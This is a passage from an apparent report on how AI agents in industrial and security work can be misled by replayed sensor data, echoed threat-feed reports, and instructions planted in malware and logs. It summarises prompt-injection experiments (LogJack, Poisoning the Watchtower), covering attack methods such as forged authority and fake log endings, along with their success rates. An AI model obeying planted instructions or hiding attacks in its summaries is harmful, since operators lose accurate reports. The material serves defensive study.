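At Natanz, an agent that read the control-room screens during the pressure attack would have seen the same looped 21-second recording as the operators. If it looked every few minutes, it would have seen normal readings and reported no problem. An agent with access to every stored value would have had a better chance of detecting the replay, because the recording repeated about 171 times an hour and real sensor noise rarely repeats exactly. However, someone would have had to build a check for such repeats in advance. That check would not have worked for the rotor speeds, which are normally constant, and an agent without a microphone would have missed the noise of the rotors slowing down.

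The agent might also have exposed the recording by acting. If it had ordered an exhaust valve to open and waited for the pressure to fall, the order would have had no effect and the replayed pressure would have continued unchanged. Vyas and colleagues' framework allows for this comparison of predicted and actual responses. An agent that only watches would not get this evidence, and one that trusts the first normal reading after its command might conclude that the problem had never existed.

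In Lviv, an agent that took temperatures from the controllers would have concluded that the water was hot and that the heating did not need restarting. A more capable model would not have corrected the temperature. The weather, calls from residents and a thermometer that does not report through the controllers could each have shown that the reading was wrong. Detectors based on the physics of a plant use the same kind of evidence, as long as the attacker has not also falsified the flows and temperatures they compare.

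The loss of view would have been a separate test for an agent. Software that keeps the last value it received when data is missing would treat a lost connection as a steady temperature. If hundreds of heating points stop reporting at once, an agent should suspect a common cause, as it should when the positions of a dozen ships jump together. It could then ask a person to look, but the water utilities in July 2026 needed people who could also run the plant by hand.

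The altered US displays show why designers of agents for supervisory systems have to decide where the agent gets its data. An agent that reads only the operators' screen receives any altered values shown there. If the attacker had altered only the screen, an agent that reads the controller directly would see the true value and could report the mismatch. But the same attackers also changed controller programs, so the controller is not a fully independent source. A separately wired sensor would be better.

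Disabled alarms would mislead an agent that waits for an alarm before it acts, because it would assume the tank was safe. An agent that reads the tank level itself and applies its own limit would still notice the tank filling, as long as the level reading was accurate. The false alarms at the Canadian fuel tank would instead make an agent act when nothing was wrong. If the agent halts a delivery at every alarm, anyone who can reach the gauge can stop the terminal. After a week of false alarms, the operators might tell the agent to ignore that gauge, and a real overflow could then go unreported.

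The US agencies warn victims to check a backup for malicious logic before restoring a controller from it. An agent that reinstalled the latest copy on its own could put the attackers' program back into the controller and report the fault as fixed. To avoid this, it would need a copy whose origin it could check.

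## Case reports of false reports in security feeds

A security team usually cannot check an address on a shared list of hostile addresses the way an engineer can check a tank gauge by measuring the tank. It relies instead on who listed the address and how many other lists include it.

### How one report spreads

*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tracked harmless programs through the industry that produces these lists. The programs imitated malware that records typing, but did not store or send what was typed. The team submitted one to each of 30 security vendors: antivirus companies, sharing platforms, and sandboxes, which run suspicious files on isolated computers to see what they do. Whenever someone ran a program, it contacted a unique address on a domain the team owned and left behind an altered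 copy of itself that carried a record of earlier runs. If another company later ran the copy, the team could see the route it had taken.

Vendors ran 20 of the 30 programs, nearly always within half an hour. Only about one submission in six led to any sharing, but four vendors passed material on to many others. A single submission to one platform led to 507 runs.

All nine domains that the team used in its three experiments were blocked or suspended. Services that translate domain names into network addresses blocked four of them within an hour to two days, and registrars suspended six, including one of those four, after 8 to 11 days. In one case the registrar publicly gave a blocklist entry as its reason. The blocklist had apparently taken the domain from a copy of the program that had gone from a hub to an unknown analyst on a German network and back. The vendors had reason to be suspicious,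 because the team had designed the programs to be judged malicious, but the domains were harmless and nobody along the route found that out in time.

Vendors also shared the domain names far more often than the programs, so most recipients got the conclusion without the file it was based on. Some may not even read the conclusion. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) points out that a structured threat report can contain detection rules that subscribers load automatically, and warns that attackers could flood a platform with bogus reports. This warning was a prediction and was not based on an actual incident.

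### Why copies look like confirmation

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the addresses the port deals with is hostile, and that a typical list contains 60% of hostile addresses and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. Each list that reaches its verdict independently multiplies the odds that an address is hostile by 60:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999} \times 60^{\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent verdicts. The chance that the address is hostile is only about 6% with one verdict, 78% with two, and 99.5% with three. If the port's agent finds an address on three lists that all copied the same hub, $n$ is still 1. An agent that counts the lists would be 99.5% sure when it should be 6% sure, and would cut off the firm that maintains the pumps.

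Galloway and colleagues warn that vendors can create an "illusion of consensus" when they reshare each other's findings. Their experiment suggests why this is hard to notice. Each copy of a program had its own digital fingerprint, and the link between a copy and its original often got lost between vendors, so a hub could receive its own finding back as if it were new.

Detectors that don't copy one another can still make the same mistake. In its last experiment, the team compressed and encrypted WinRAR, an ordinary file-compression program, in a way that malware authors also use. Between 31 and 40 of 72 antivirus detectors flagged the result, apparently because of the compression and encryption.

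### Forged traffic against Tor relays

In October 2024 an attacker caused legitimate security systems to send false reports of abuse. Tor hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteer-run relays, and servers called directory authorities maintain the list of relays. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account of the attack, operators of directory authorities and then of relays began receiving complaints on 20 October that their machines were scanning other people's computers.

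The relays had not scanned anyone. The attacker had sent out connection requests with the relays' addresses on them, which is possible because senders fill in their own address on each internet packet. Osservatorio Nessuno (2024), an Italian digital-rights group, adds that the attacker targeted decoy systems and networks whose intrusion detection sends complaints, sometimes automatically. The complaints went to hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner, and some hosts blocked or suspended the relays.

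According to Osservatorio Nessuno, the complaints alleged many failed logins. The complaining systems had probably recorded only requests to open a connection and reported them as attempted break-ins. A computer that receives a request with a forged sender address replies to that address, so the attacker never gets the reply and normally can't complete the connection, let alone try a password.

Those misdirected replies were the best evidence of forgery, because they showed that a relay whose address the attacker had used was receiving answers to requests it had never sent. In the comments on the gus post, one operator counted 431 such packets at one relay and 66 at another, and none at any machine that had never been a relay. A hosting company that looked only at the complaints would not have found the evidence that cleared the relays, because it was at the relays themselves.

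Counting the complainants would not have exposed the false reports, because many separate networks complained, each from its own logs, and all were wrong for the same reason, as ships receiving the same false satellite signal would be. The Tor Project traced much of the reporting to a single website and thought that a refusal to investigate had made the damage worse.

The Tor Project reported that the attack temporarily took a few relays offline, caused their operators a lot of needless work and had no effect on Tor users. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported that some users had been blocked and that the attackers boasted of partly halting Tor. The Tor Project can see far more of its network than outsiders can, but it also has a reason to reassure its users.

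The Tor community found the source of the forged packets and got it shut down on 7 November, with help from a group called InterSecLab and from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet-wide scanning, but complaints continued. A reply to Gus's *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* on the operators' mailing list predicted more days of fallout while hosting companies worked through mistaken complaints, and advised operators to check the timestamp on any new one. The Tor Project gave operators a template letter to send to their hosting companies, which could help only if someone at the company read it. One operator wrote that a different provider had since closed a relay without asking any questions. Others reported that forged traffic was continuing, and asked who had been responsible but got no answer.

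### Altered samples on VirusTotal

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE, includes a case in which somebody appears to have used VirusTotal, a service that lets antivirus companies see the files people submit, to mislead those companies. The original text of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study* (keithmanville, 2020), credits McAfee's threat researchers, who had noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar and they all had the same creation time, because somebody had used a rewriting tool to turn one real sample into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors still labelled them as the ransomware.

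Anyone counting samples would have seen signs of an outbreak that was not happening. It is less clear whether the labels were wrong, since the files did derive from real ransomware. According to the ATLAS case text, the variants also poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise the family. That is plausible, and Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown in the laboratory that attackers can get harmless files labelled as malicious and that these labels then contaminate shared datasets. But the ATLAS text identifies no affected model and includes no measurement of changes in any detector. The motive is also unknown, and a careless researcher could have produced the same files.

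The case now appears in several databases. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* classes it as an incident with an unknown perpetrator, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes it in nearly the same words and also credits McAfee. An agent that searched for corroboration would find three entries that all come from one investigation.

### Boasts about industrial sites

Hacktivists often announce their successes on the messaging service Telegram, and threat reports repeat the announcements. Pro-Russian groups "regularly make false or exaggerated claims" about attacks on infrastructure, according to CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which the FBI, the National Security Agency and many foreign partners co-wrote. The groups repeat each other's posts and create new groups to repeat their own, so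 several channels reporting the same intrusion may belong to one group.

In September 2025 a group called TwoNet announced that it had disrupted a water facility, supposedly a Dutch one (The Record, *Pro-Russian hackers caught bragging about attack on fake water utility*). The facility was a decoy that the security company Forescout (2025) had put on the internet to observe attackers. Forescout's logs show that the intruder defaced the operator screen's login page, removed the controllers from the system's data sources so that the readings stopped updating, changed set points, and switched off logs and alarms. Forescout also reviewed the group's other claims, some of which appear below along with an earlier claim by another group.

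| Claim | What others found |
|---|---|
| TwoNet, September 2025: disruption of a water facility | Forescout's own decoy |
| A TwoNet associate, September 2025: over 1,000 cameras and the heating and ventilation of an Italian regional council | The council said that the cameras were not in government buildings and denied the rest |
| A post that TwoNet forwarded, September 2025: control panels of European solar plants | The pictures showed a common device, and Forescout found more than 50 of them reachable from the internet, which does not prove that anyone got in |
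| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, March 2024: a French hydroelectric station | A mill, according to Le Monde |

Axios' *Russia-linked hackers claim cyberattacks on U.S., French and Polish water utilities* (2024) and Newsweek both relied on Le Monde for their reports about the mill.

Some of these claims were honest mistakes. Axios writes that the hackers believed they were breaking into a dam. The industrial-security specialist Dale Peterson (2025) infers from TwoNet's bragging that its members thought the water utility was real. Judging whether a source is sincere would not have exposed either error. The owners of the mill and the decoy knew the truth, but an agent reading Telegram would have had no access to them.

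Dismissing every such claim would also be a mistake. The group behind the mill claim also claimed attacks on American water systems, and in Muleshoe, Texas, hackers made a water tower overflow, spilling tens of thousands of gallons into the street. CISA and its partners say the groups often misunderstand the processes they interfere with, but also record physical damage. An agent that reads such a claim about a neighbouring port could reasonably alert a person and look for unusual logins on its own network. If it closed the terminal because of the claim alone, anyone with a Telegram account could cause a closure by posting a false one.

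### Malware with text for AI analysts

Security teams now use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors have begun to include text aimed at those models. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program that its author had named Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text inside the program that told any AI model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

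The passage failed against both OpenAI models that Check Point tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, which went on with the analysis. The program looked like an experiment, because it set up resources it never used and printed the data it gathered on the screen. The test was small, with two models in one company's set-up, and Check Point claims only that the text fails against some models.

*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, analyses working malware that steals passwords and browser data from Mac computers. It attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages, which report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, along with bogus security warnings. The text also imitates the markers that analysis software uses to separate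 a file's contents from its own instructions. SentinelLABS thinks the aim was to make an AI agent cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

SentinelLABS reported no test of that against a model, so whether it works is unknown. The detection engines on VirusTotal that inspect files without running them did not flag the sample, but that is not evidence that the text fooled an AI agent. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless presents the attacker's aim as a result, reporting that the messages cause AI tools to misinterpret the file or abort.

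Skynet's text is a planted instruction. Gaslight's is closer to false content, since a message about a full disk gives no order. It can mislead only a model that mistakes part of the file for a report from its own system, and the research on role confusion suggests that models can make this mistake. SentinelLABS advises developers to treat everything in a sample as hostile input and to be prepared to keep such text away from the model. It also lists two other pieces of malware with text meant to disrupt AI analysis, so more than one author has used the idea.

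### What carries over to industrial operators

No industrial operator, or AI agent working for one, acted on a false report in any of these cases. The Tor attack affected volunteers and hosting companies, the altered samples affected antivirus vendors, and neither Check Point nor SentinelLABS names a victim of the malware it describes. Industrial sites appear only in the boasts, and the site in the best-documented boast had no operator. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often plants block addresses automatically, or how much a wrong block harms them.

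But the port's office network depends on the same kinds of services. If somebody forged traffic from the address of the firm that maintains the pumps, complaints could lead the firm's hosting company to suspend the firm's account. The port would then lose remote maintenance even if its own agent had done nothing.

The forger could also send some of that traffic to the port. The agent would then find the firm's address both on a threat list and in the port's own firewall log, so even a cautious rule that required both would allow the block. The log would correctly record the address on the packet, but the firm would not have sent it. To check independently, the agent would have to look for a completed connection, which a forger can't normally make, or have someone telephone the firm.

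## Experiments with instructions planted in what agents read

Check Point tested Skynet's planted text on only two models. Larger experiments test many planted texts on several models and report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the manipulated input produced the result the attacker intended.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with defining indirect prompt injection in 2023, for web content that a model retrieves. Other researchers extended the attack to documents, emails and the files that coding assistants read. One attack on coding assistants succeeded in up to 84% of trials. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the commercial office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which planted text could extract data without any action by the user.

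AgentDojo, from 2024, is an environment in which researchers can try attacks and defences on agents that use tools. Shared tests like this make results comparable, but a defence's score depends on which attacks the test contains.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps rewriting the planted text until it works. According to Shah, Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences this way in 2025 and defeated them all. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than a fixed set of attacks, as they did when Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-OSS-20B. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts, who wrote the attacks, and when.

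### Rates for models released in 2026

In the system card published with GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, OpenAI reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure their robustness. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its contests earlier in the year. The attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, an attacker allowed 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

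OpenAI also ran its own automated attacker, called GPT-Red, and found that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. That is about an eighteenfold drop in successful attacks, compared with a threefold improvement in the Gray Swan test. Some of the gap exists because the two tests count attempts differently, and some probably because OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker that it uses for this test. The Gray Swan figure has a different weakness, because people wrote those attacks before Astra came out and had no chance to adapt them to it.

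| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collection | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan's collection | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's figure for indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
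| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards on | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

The GPT-6 Sol figure is OpenAI's, from 7 October. Cross contrasts it with the same model's 99.99% resistance to direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text, though industrial agents mostly face indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in results for the previous generation.

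The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, come from VentureBeat's account of the system card. They show how much the setting matters, since the same model resisted every attack in the coding environment and failed in most scenarios on a graphical interface. They also show what repetition does. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

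$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 17.8%, the attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and would be almost certain to succeed within 30. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. The attack probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

The same formula gives a rough upper limit on the chance that an attacker who doesn't learn from failures gets at least one text through. For 100 texts planted in the port's logs, the limit is 19% at Astra's rate of 0.21% and 95% at GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%. An attacker who does learn could exceed these limits, but an outsider who writes to a log usually can't see how the agent reacted, so learning is slower than in a laboratory.

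Anthropic's later models resist planted instructions better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews Anthropic's card for its November model, which again has a section on prompt injection. The rates in the table therefore don't cover the newest models on sale in December.

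### Planted repair commands in cloud logs

System cards mostly report tests of agents that write code or operate a computer for a user. LogJack tests an agent closer to what an industrial operator needs, one that reads the logs of cloud servers and runs commands to repair faults. At the port, a stranger could write to such logs by typing something that causes an error on the website where shipping agents book berths.

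Shah built 42 entries in five kinds of cloud record. Ten were harmless, and 32 contained a planted command that would have widened access rights, copied data out, changed settings, created new resources or run an outsider's program. The test software gave each agent tools to read the records and issue commands, and intercepted every command before it ran.

Each of eight models was tested under three prompts. The active prompt told the agent it could investigate and fix problems. The passive prompt added that it should report its findings and not run any fixes. The encouraged prompt told it to carry out any fix directly. Each model was given each entry five times under each prompt, so the 32 planted commands gave 160 trials per model and prompt.

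Shah counts a hijack when the agent's first dangerous command matches the planted one word for word. A second measure, influence, counts any dangerous command. The results in the table are for the active prompt, except in the passive prompt's column.

| Model | Hijacked | Hijacked, passive prompt | Any dangerous command | Flagged the planted text | Dangerous commands on harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
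| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

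Adding an instruction to report problems and not fix them protected nearly every model. This is easy to do, but it also stops a repair agent from doing its job. The effect of the encouraged prompt varied by model. On the six entries that tried to make the agent run an outsider's program, GPT-4o complied in 22 of 30 trials under the active prompt and 28 under the encouraged one, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never complied with these six entries under any prompt.

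### Why the eight models differ so much

Llama's rate is partly due to its general readiness to act. It ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless entries, some of which described an old incident and the repair that had already ended it. A model that carries out any repair it finds in a log will also carry out one planted by an attacker, and Shah notes that such an agent is dangerous even without an attacker. At the port, it might repeat last year's fix on a server that no longer needs it.

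That can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, which almost never ran dangerous commands on harmless entries but followed the planted command in more than half of the trials. They seem to have responded to how the planted text was written. In all five trials with each entry, GPT-4o resisted one that openly claimed to override its instructions but followed one that imitated the company's own repair procedure, with a made-up document number. When Devstral 2 ran a planted command, its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution.

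Recognising planted text helps agents resist it, but the table shows that agents can recognise it and still obey. Opus 4.6 flagged more of the planted texts than Sonnet 4.6, but it ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials, while Sonnet never ran it. GPT-4o and Devstral 2 flagged about the same share as each other, but GPT-4o followed the command more than three times as often.

Some of these gaps arise because the word-for-word measure counts a model that rewrites the planted command before running it as influenced, not hijacked. In one case Shah describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a command was suspicious and deleted the outside address it would have sent data to, but ran the rest, which changed a setting in a production system. Similar cases may explain part of Devstral's gap between 15.6% and 57.5%.

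The influence measure, by contrast, can overstate the effect of planted text, because it also counts dangerous commands that the model would have run anyway. Opus 4.6 ran such commands slightly more often on harmless entries than on entries with planted text, so there is no sign that the planted text made it more dangerous overall. Sonnet 4.6 ran none on harmless entries but ran some in 19.4% of the trials with planted text, so the planted text probably did affect its actions, even though it never ran the planted command.

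The three models with the highest rates are also the oldest in the set. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and developers have since trained their models much harder to resist planted instructions. Age is only a partial explanation, because the five newer models still range from 0% to 33.1%. Shah did not vary age, size or training separately, and outsiders know little about how most of these companies train their models. Explanations for the spread are therefore plausible but less certain than the spread itself.

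The published 95% interval for Llama, 79.9% to 91.2%, was calculated as if all 160 trials were independent, although they are five repeats of 32 texts by one person. A different author's 32 texts could move the rates by more than the intervals suggest. A program sorted the commands into dangerous and safe by matching patterns, a method that Shah calls brittle. Sonnet's 0% comes from a fixed set of texts, which nobody in the study rewrote after seeing Sonnet resist them.

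Shah also tested the planted entries on filters that cloud providers sell to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure filter caught one of the 32, an open-source classifier also caught one, and Google's filter caught none. Amazon's filter did not examine the entries because it does not inspect the results that tools return. The filters did recognise the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. Apparently, the timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like routine operations. This is a serious weakness for an operator that relies on such a filter.

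The agents in LogJack could issue any command, so the rates are an upper limit for agents with narrower tools. Some designs limit an agent's authority for this reason. Separate studies test control software, where the command would move a valve.

### Hiding an attack from a security assistant

An agent that only writes reports cannot carry out planted commands, but the commands could still mislead people who read its reports. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested an assistant for security teams that reads logs and produces only text. Attackers control part of what these logs contain, because a server records the web address they request, the username they try and the name their software gives itself. They can put a message to the assistant in any of these fields.

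Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 artificial log entries for each of 48 conditions, which combined three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence. In each condition, 120 entries recorded attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to run commands on a database, and 80 were harmless. The researchers added a planted text to each attack entry. Depending on the task, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each entry as malicious or benign, summarised the incident, or recommended a response.

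Plain commands to disregard earlier instructions, the classic form of the attack, never got a malicious entry labelled benign. They worked slightly more often on the other tasks, with a success rate that reached 15% in one condition. Text made to look encoded never worked, but its words were still in plain language, so this result is weak evidence about text that is really encoded.

Texts that forged authority worked far better. They posed as a note from a senior member of the security team who had already cleared the entry. Without a defence, the assistant labelled 68% of the malicious entries benign, or about 82 of 120. A fourth kind of text imitated the structure of the log file and added a false verdict where the entry seemed to end. Also without a defence, it succeeded on 17% of labels and 96% of summaries.

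LogJack found the same preference. GPT-4o refused an open override but obeyed instructions that imitated the company's paperwork, and GPT-4o mini did much the same with instructions forged to look like a colleague's. Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's source by its style would explain both results, though neither experiment examined the models' internals to check. Testing a security assistant only with crude override commands would miss the disguised instructions that work.

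### What the defences achieved

All three defences put each field of the log between tags and told the model that the content was untrusted data. One used only this step. Another also removed words and phrases typical of planted instructions before the model read the entry. The third added a fixed form for the output, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared sentences. Averaged over the four kinds of text and the three tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with the tags alone, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with the fixed-form output.

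The averages make all of them look better than they are, because two of the four kinds of planted text rarely worked in the first place. A real attacker would choose a kind that works, so the right-hand columns of the table use, for each task, the kind with the highest success rate in Pandey and Bhujang's results.

| Defence | Average success rate | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
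|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags around each field | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed-form output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed-form output has the lowest average but is not the best choice against an attacker who picks the strongest text. For labels it did worse than the tags alone, at 33% against 17%, a difference larger than the margin of 7 to 9 percentage points that Pandey and Bhujang give for most rates. The gaps between the keyword filter and fixed-form output on summaries and recommendations are within that margin. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the output comes too late, after the model has read the forged note and given it weight. That would explain why the restriction fails to help but not why the rate nearly doubles, so there may be another cause.

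Nobody tested the keyword filter and the fixed-form output together, although an operator could easily use both. A keyword filter works best on phrases its author has thought of, and an attacker who knew the list would avoid the phrases on it. The test texts were fixed in advance, so the 11.8% is what remained when nobody had adapted the texts to the defence. These results fit David C's argument for the National Cyber Security Centre that such measures reduce the risk without removing it.

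### Why summaries fare worse than labels

To label an entry, the model makes one decision, and the sign of the attack is usually in the same line as the planted text. To write a summary, the model also has to decide which events matter, what to leave out and how strongly to word the rest. Planted text can influence any of these decisions and make the summary misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

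In the undefended summaries, the imitated log structure never led the model to state explicitly that the entry was benign, but in 96% of them the model omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that checked the assistant's output for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of these cases.

Part of the difference between labels and summaries comes from how Pandey and Bhujang count failures. A label counts as a failure only if it is "benign", while a summary can fail in several ways, some of which require judgement. But partial failures of labels, where the model downgraded an entry without clearing it, were below 8% in every condition. Including them would still leave the failure rate for labels far below that for summaries.

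The effect also depends on the kind of planted text. Imitated structure works on summaries because a summary depends on where the record begins and ends, and a model that mistakes a false ending for the real one may stop weighing what came before. Forged authority was the stronger attack on labels in the undefended setting, perhaps because a model that must give a single verdict gives weight to one that somebody seems to have given already. Pandey and Bhujang offer similar explanations but did not test them separately.

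For the port, the summary is often the output that matters most. A security agent might condense a night of firewall logs into a paragraph for the morning shift. If somebody spent that night guessing passwords on the terminal's remote-maintenance account but the paragraph describes routine traffic, the shift has no reason to open the logs. Labels are easier to check, because a person can count the entries the agent cleared or look at a sample. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the agent cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an entry is harmless, and that a person review the case before the team drops it.

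Recommendations had lower success rates than summaries, but each success was an explicit piece of bad advice, that a real attack needed no action.

### What one older model can show

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested only GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, almost two years before the study. Pandey and Bhujang call their results a snapshot, and one of their side experiments shows how fast such results go out of date. They wrote a simple program that imitated an AI analyst, with success rates set from earlier publications on prompt injection. The program predicted that plain override commands would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended assistant, but the real figure was 0%. Across the 48 conditions, the program's predictions were off by an average of 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task.

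The LogJack results point the same way. Eight models given the same prompt ranged from 0% to 86.2%, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the rest. GPT-4o mini may be worse than current models at all of these tasks, as the fall in OpenAI's own figures suggests. But those figures come from coding, tool use and computer use, and a model that ignores hostile instructions in those settings could still leave an attack out of a summary.

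Forged authority is the weakness most worth retesting. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5, even though Mythos 5.1 had the company's best result at resisting indirect injection. The audit behind this finding covered the model's general behaviour, not its response to text planted in logs, so it is only weak evidence that messages forged to look like they come from colleagues could still work.

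Real logs also contain cut-off lines, reformatted fields and vendor-specific conventions that the artificial logs lacked, and these could destroy planted text or help disguise it. The experiment did not include an assistant that searches the logs itself. Such an assistant could read the entries around a suspicious one, but it would also encounter more planted text.

Pandey and Bhujang built their software so that others can repeat the tests. An operator choosing a security assistant could run the 48 conditions on the exact model and prompt it plans to use, and repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model. A high success rate for the planted instructions would be a good reason not to connect the logs, but a low rate would be weaker evidence that connecting them is safe, because the vendor may have trained its model on the same published texts.

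## Experiments with false but plausible reports and telemetry

A report can mislead an agent without containing any instruction, but a model can also misread a genuine report. Experiments with false reports therefore need a baseline that measures how often models make mistakes on genuine ones.

### How well language models read honest reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports on hacking campaigns, which averaged 3,009 words. Earlier tests had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs, and several found precision above 80%. The table shows the range across the three models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model found.

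| What the model had to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (the group and its starting date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software vulnerabilities the group exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| How the group got in | 53–68% | 74–83% |

About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues attribute such errors to background material, because real reports often mention other groups and older incidents that the models confuse with the main findings. At the port, an agent might interrupt the terminal's work to patch a flaw that a report mentioned only in passing. Adding examples to the prompt or training the models further improved performance on some items but reduced it on others. Further training raised Gemini's precision on how the group got in from 68% to 89%, but lowered its precision on campaigns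 from 77% to 61%.

Mezzi and colleagues also asked the models each question ten times, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The confidence intervals for the scores were at most 2 percentage points wide when the models extracted facts from a report, and up to 6 points wide when they answered from memory. That is less inconsistency than the paper's title suggests, but the scores may understate it, because a model that lists one wrong vulnerability in one run and a different wrong one in the next gets the same score both times.

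Calibration matters more to an agent that acts alone. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The usual measure sorts the answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose confidence outsiders could calculate, scored 0.16 for group names and 0.28 for vulnerabilities, and further training worsened its score for campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48. A port that let its agent patch without asking whenever the model was 90% confident would be relying on a confidence level that is off by 28 points on average. The score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence,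 so it can't by itself support Mezzi and colleagues' description of the models as overconfident.

All three models date from 2024. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, along with models and agents specialised for security, in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They sorted the failures by cause. Each share below is a share of all cases tested, and one case can have several causes.

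| Cause of failure | General models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that contradict one another or are out of date | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Threats unlike those the model knows | 33.7% | 31.1% |
| Coincidences taken for connections | 20.4% | 11.6% |

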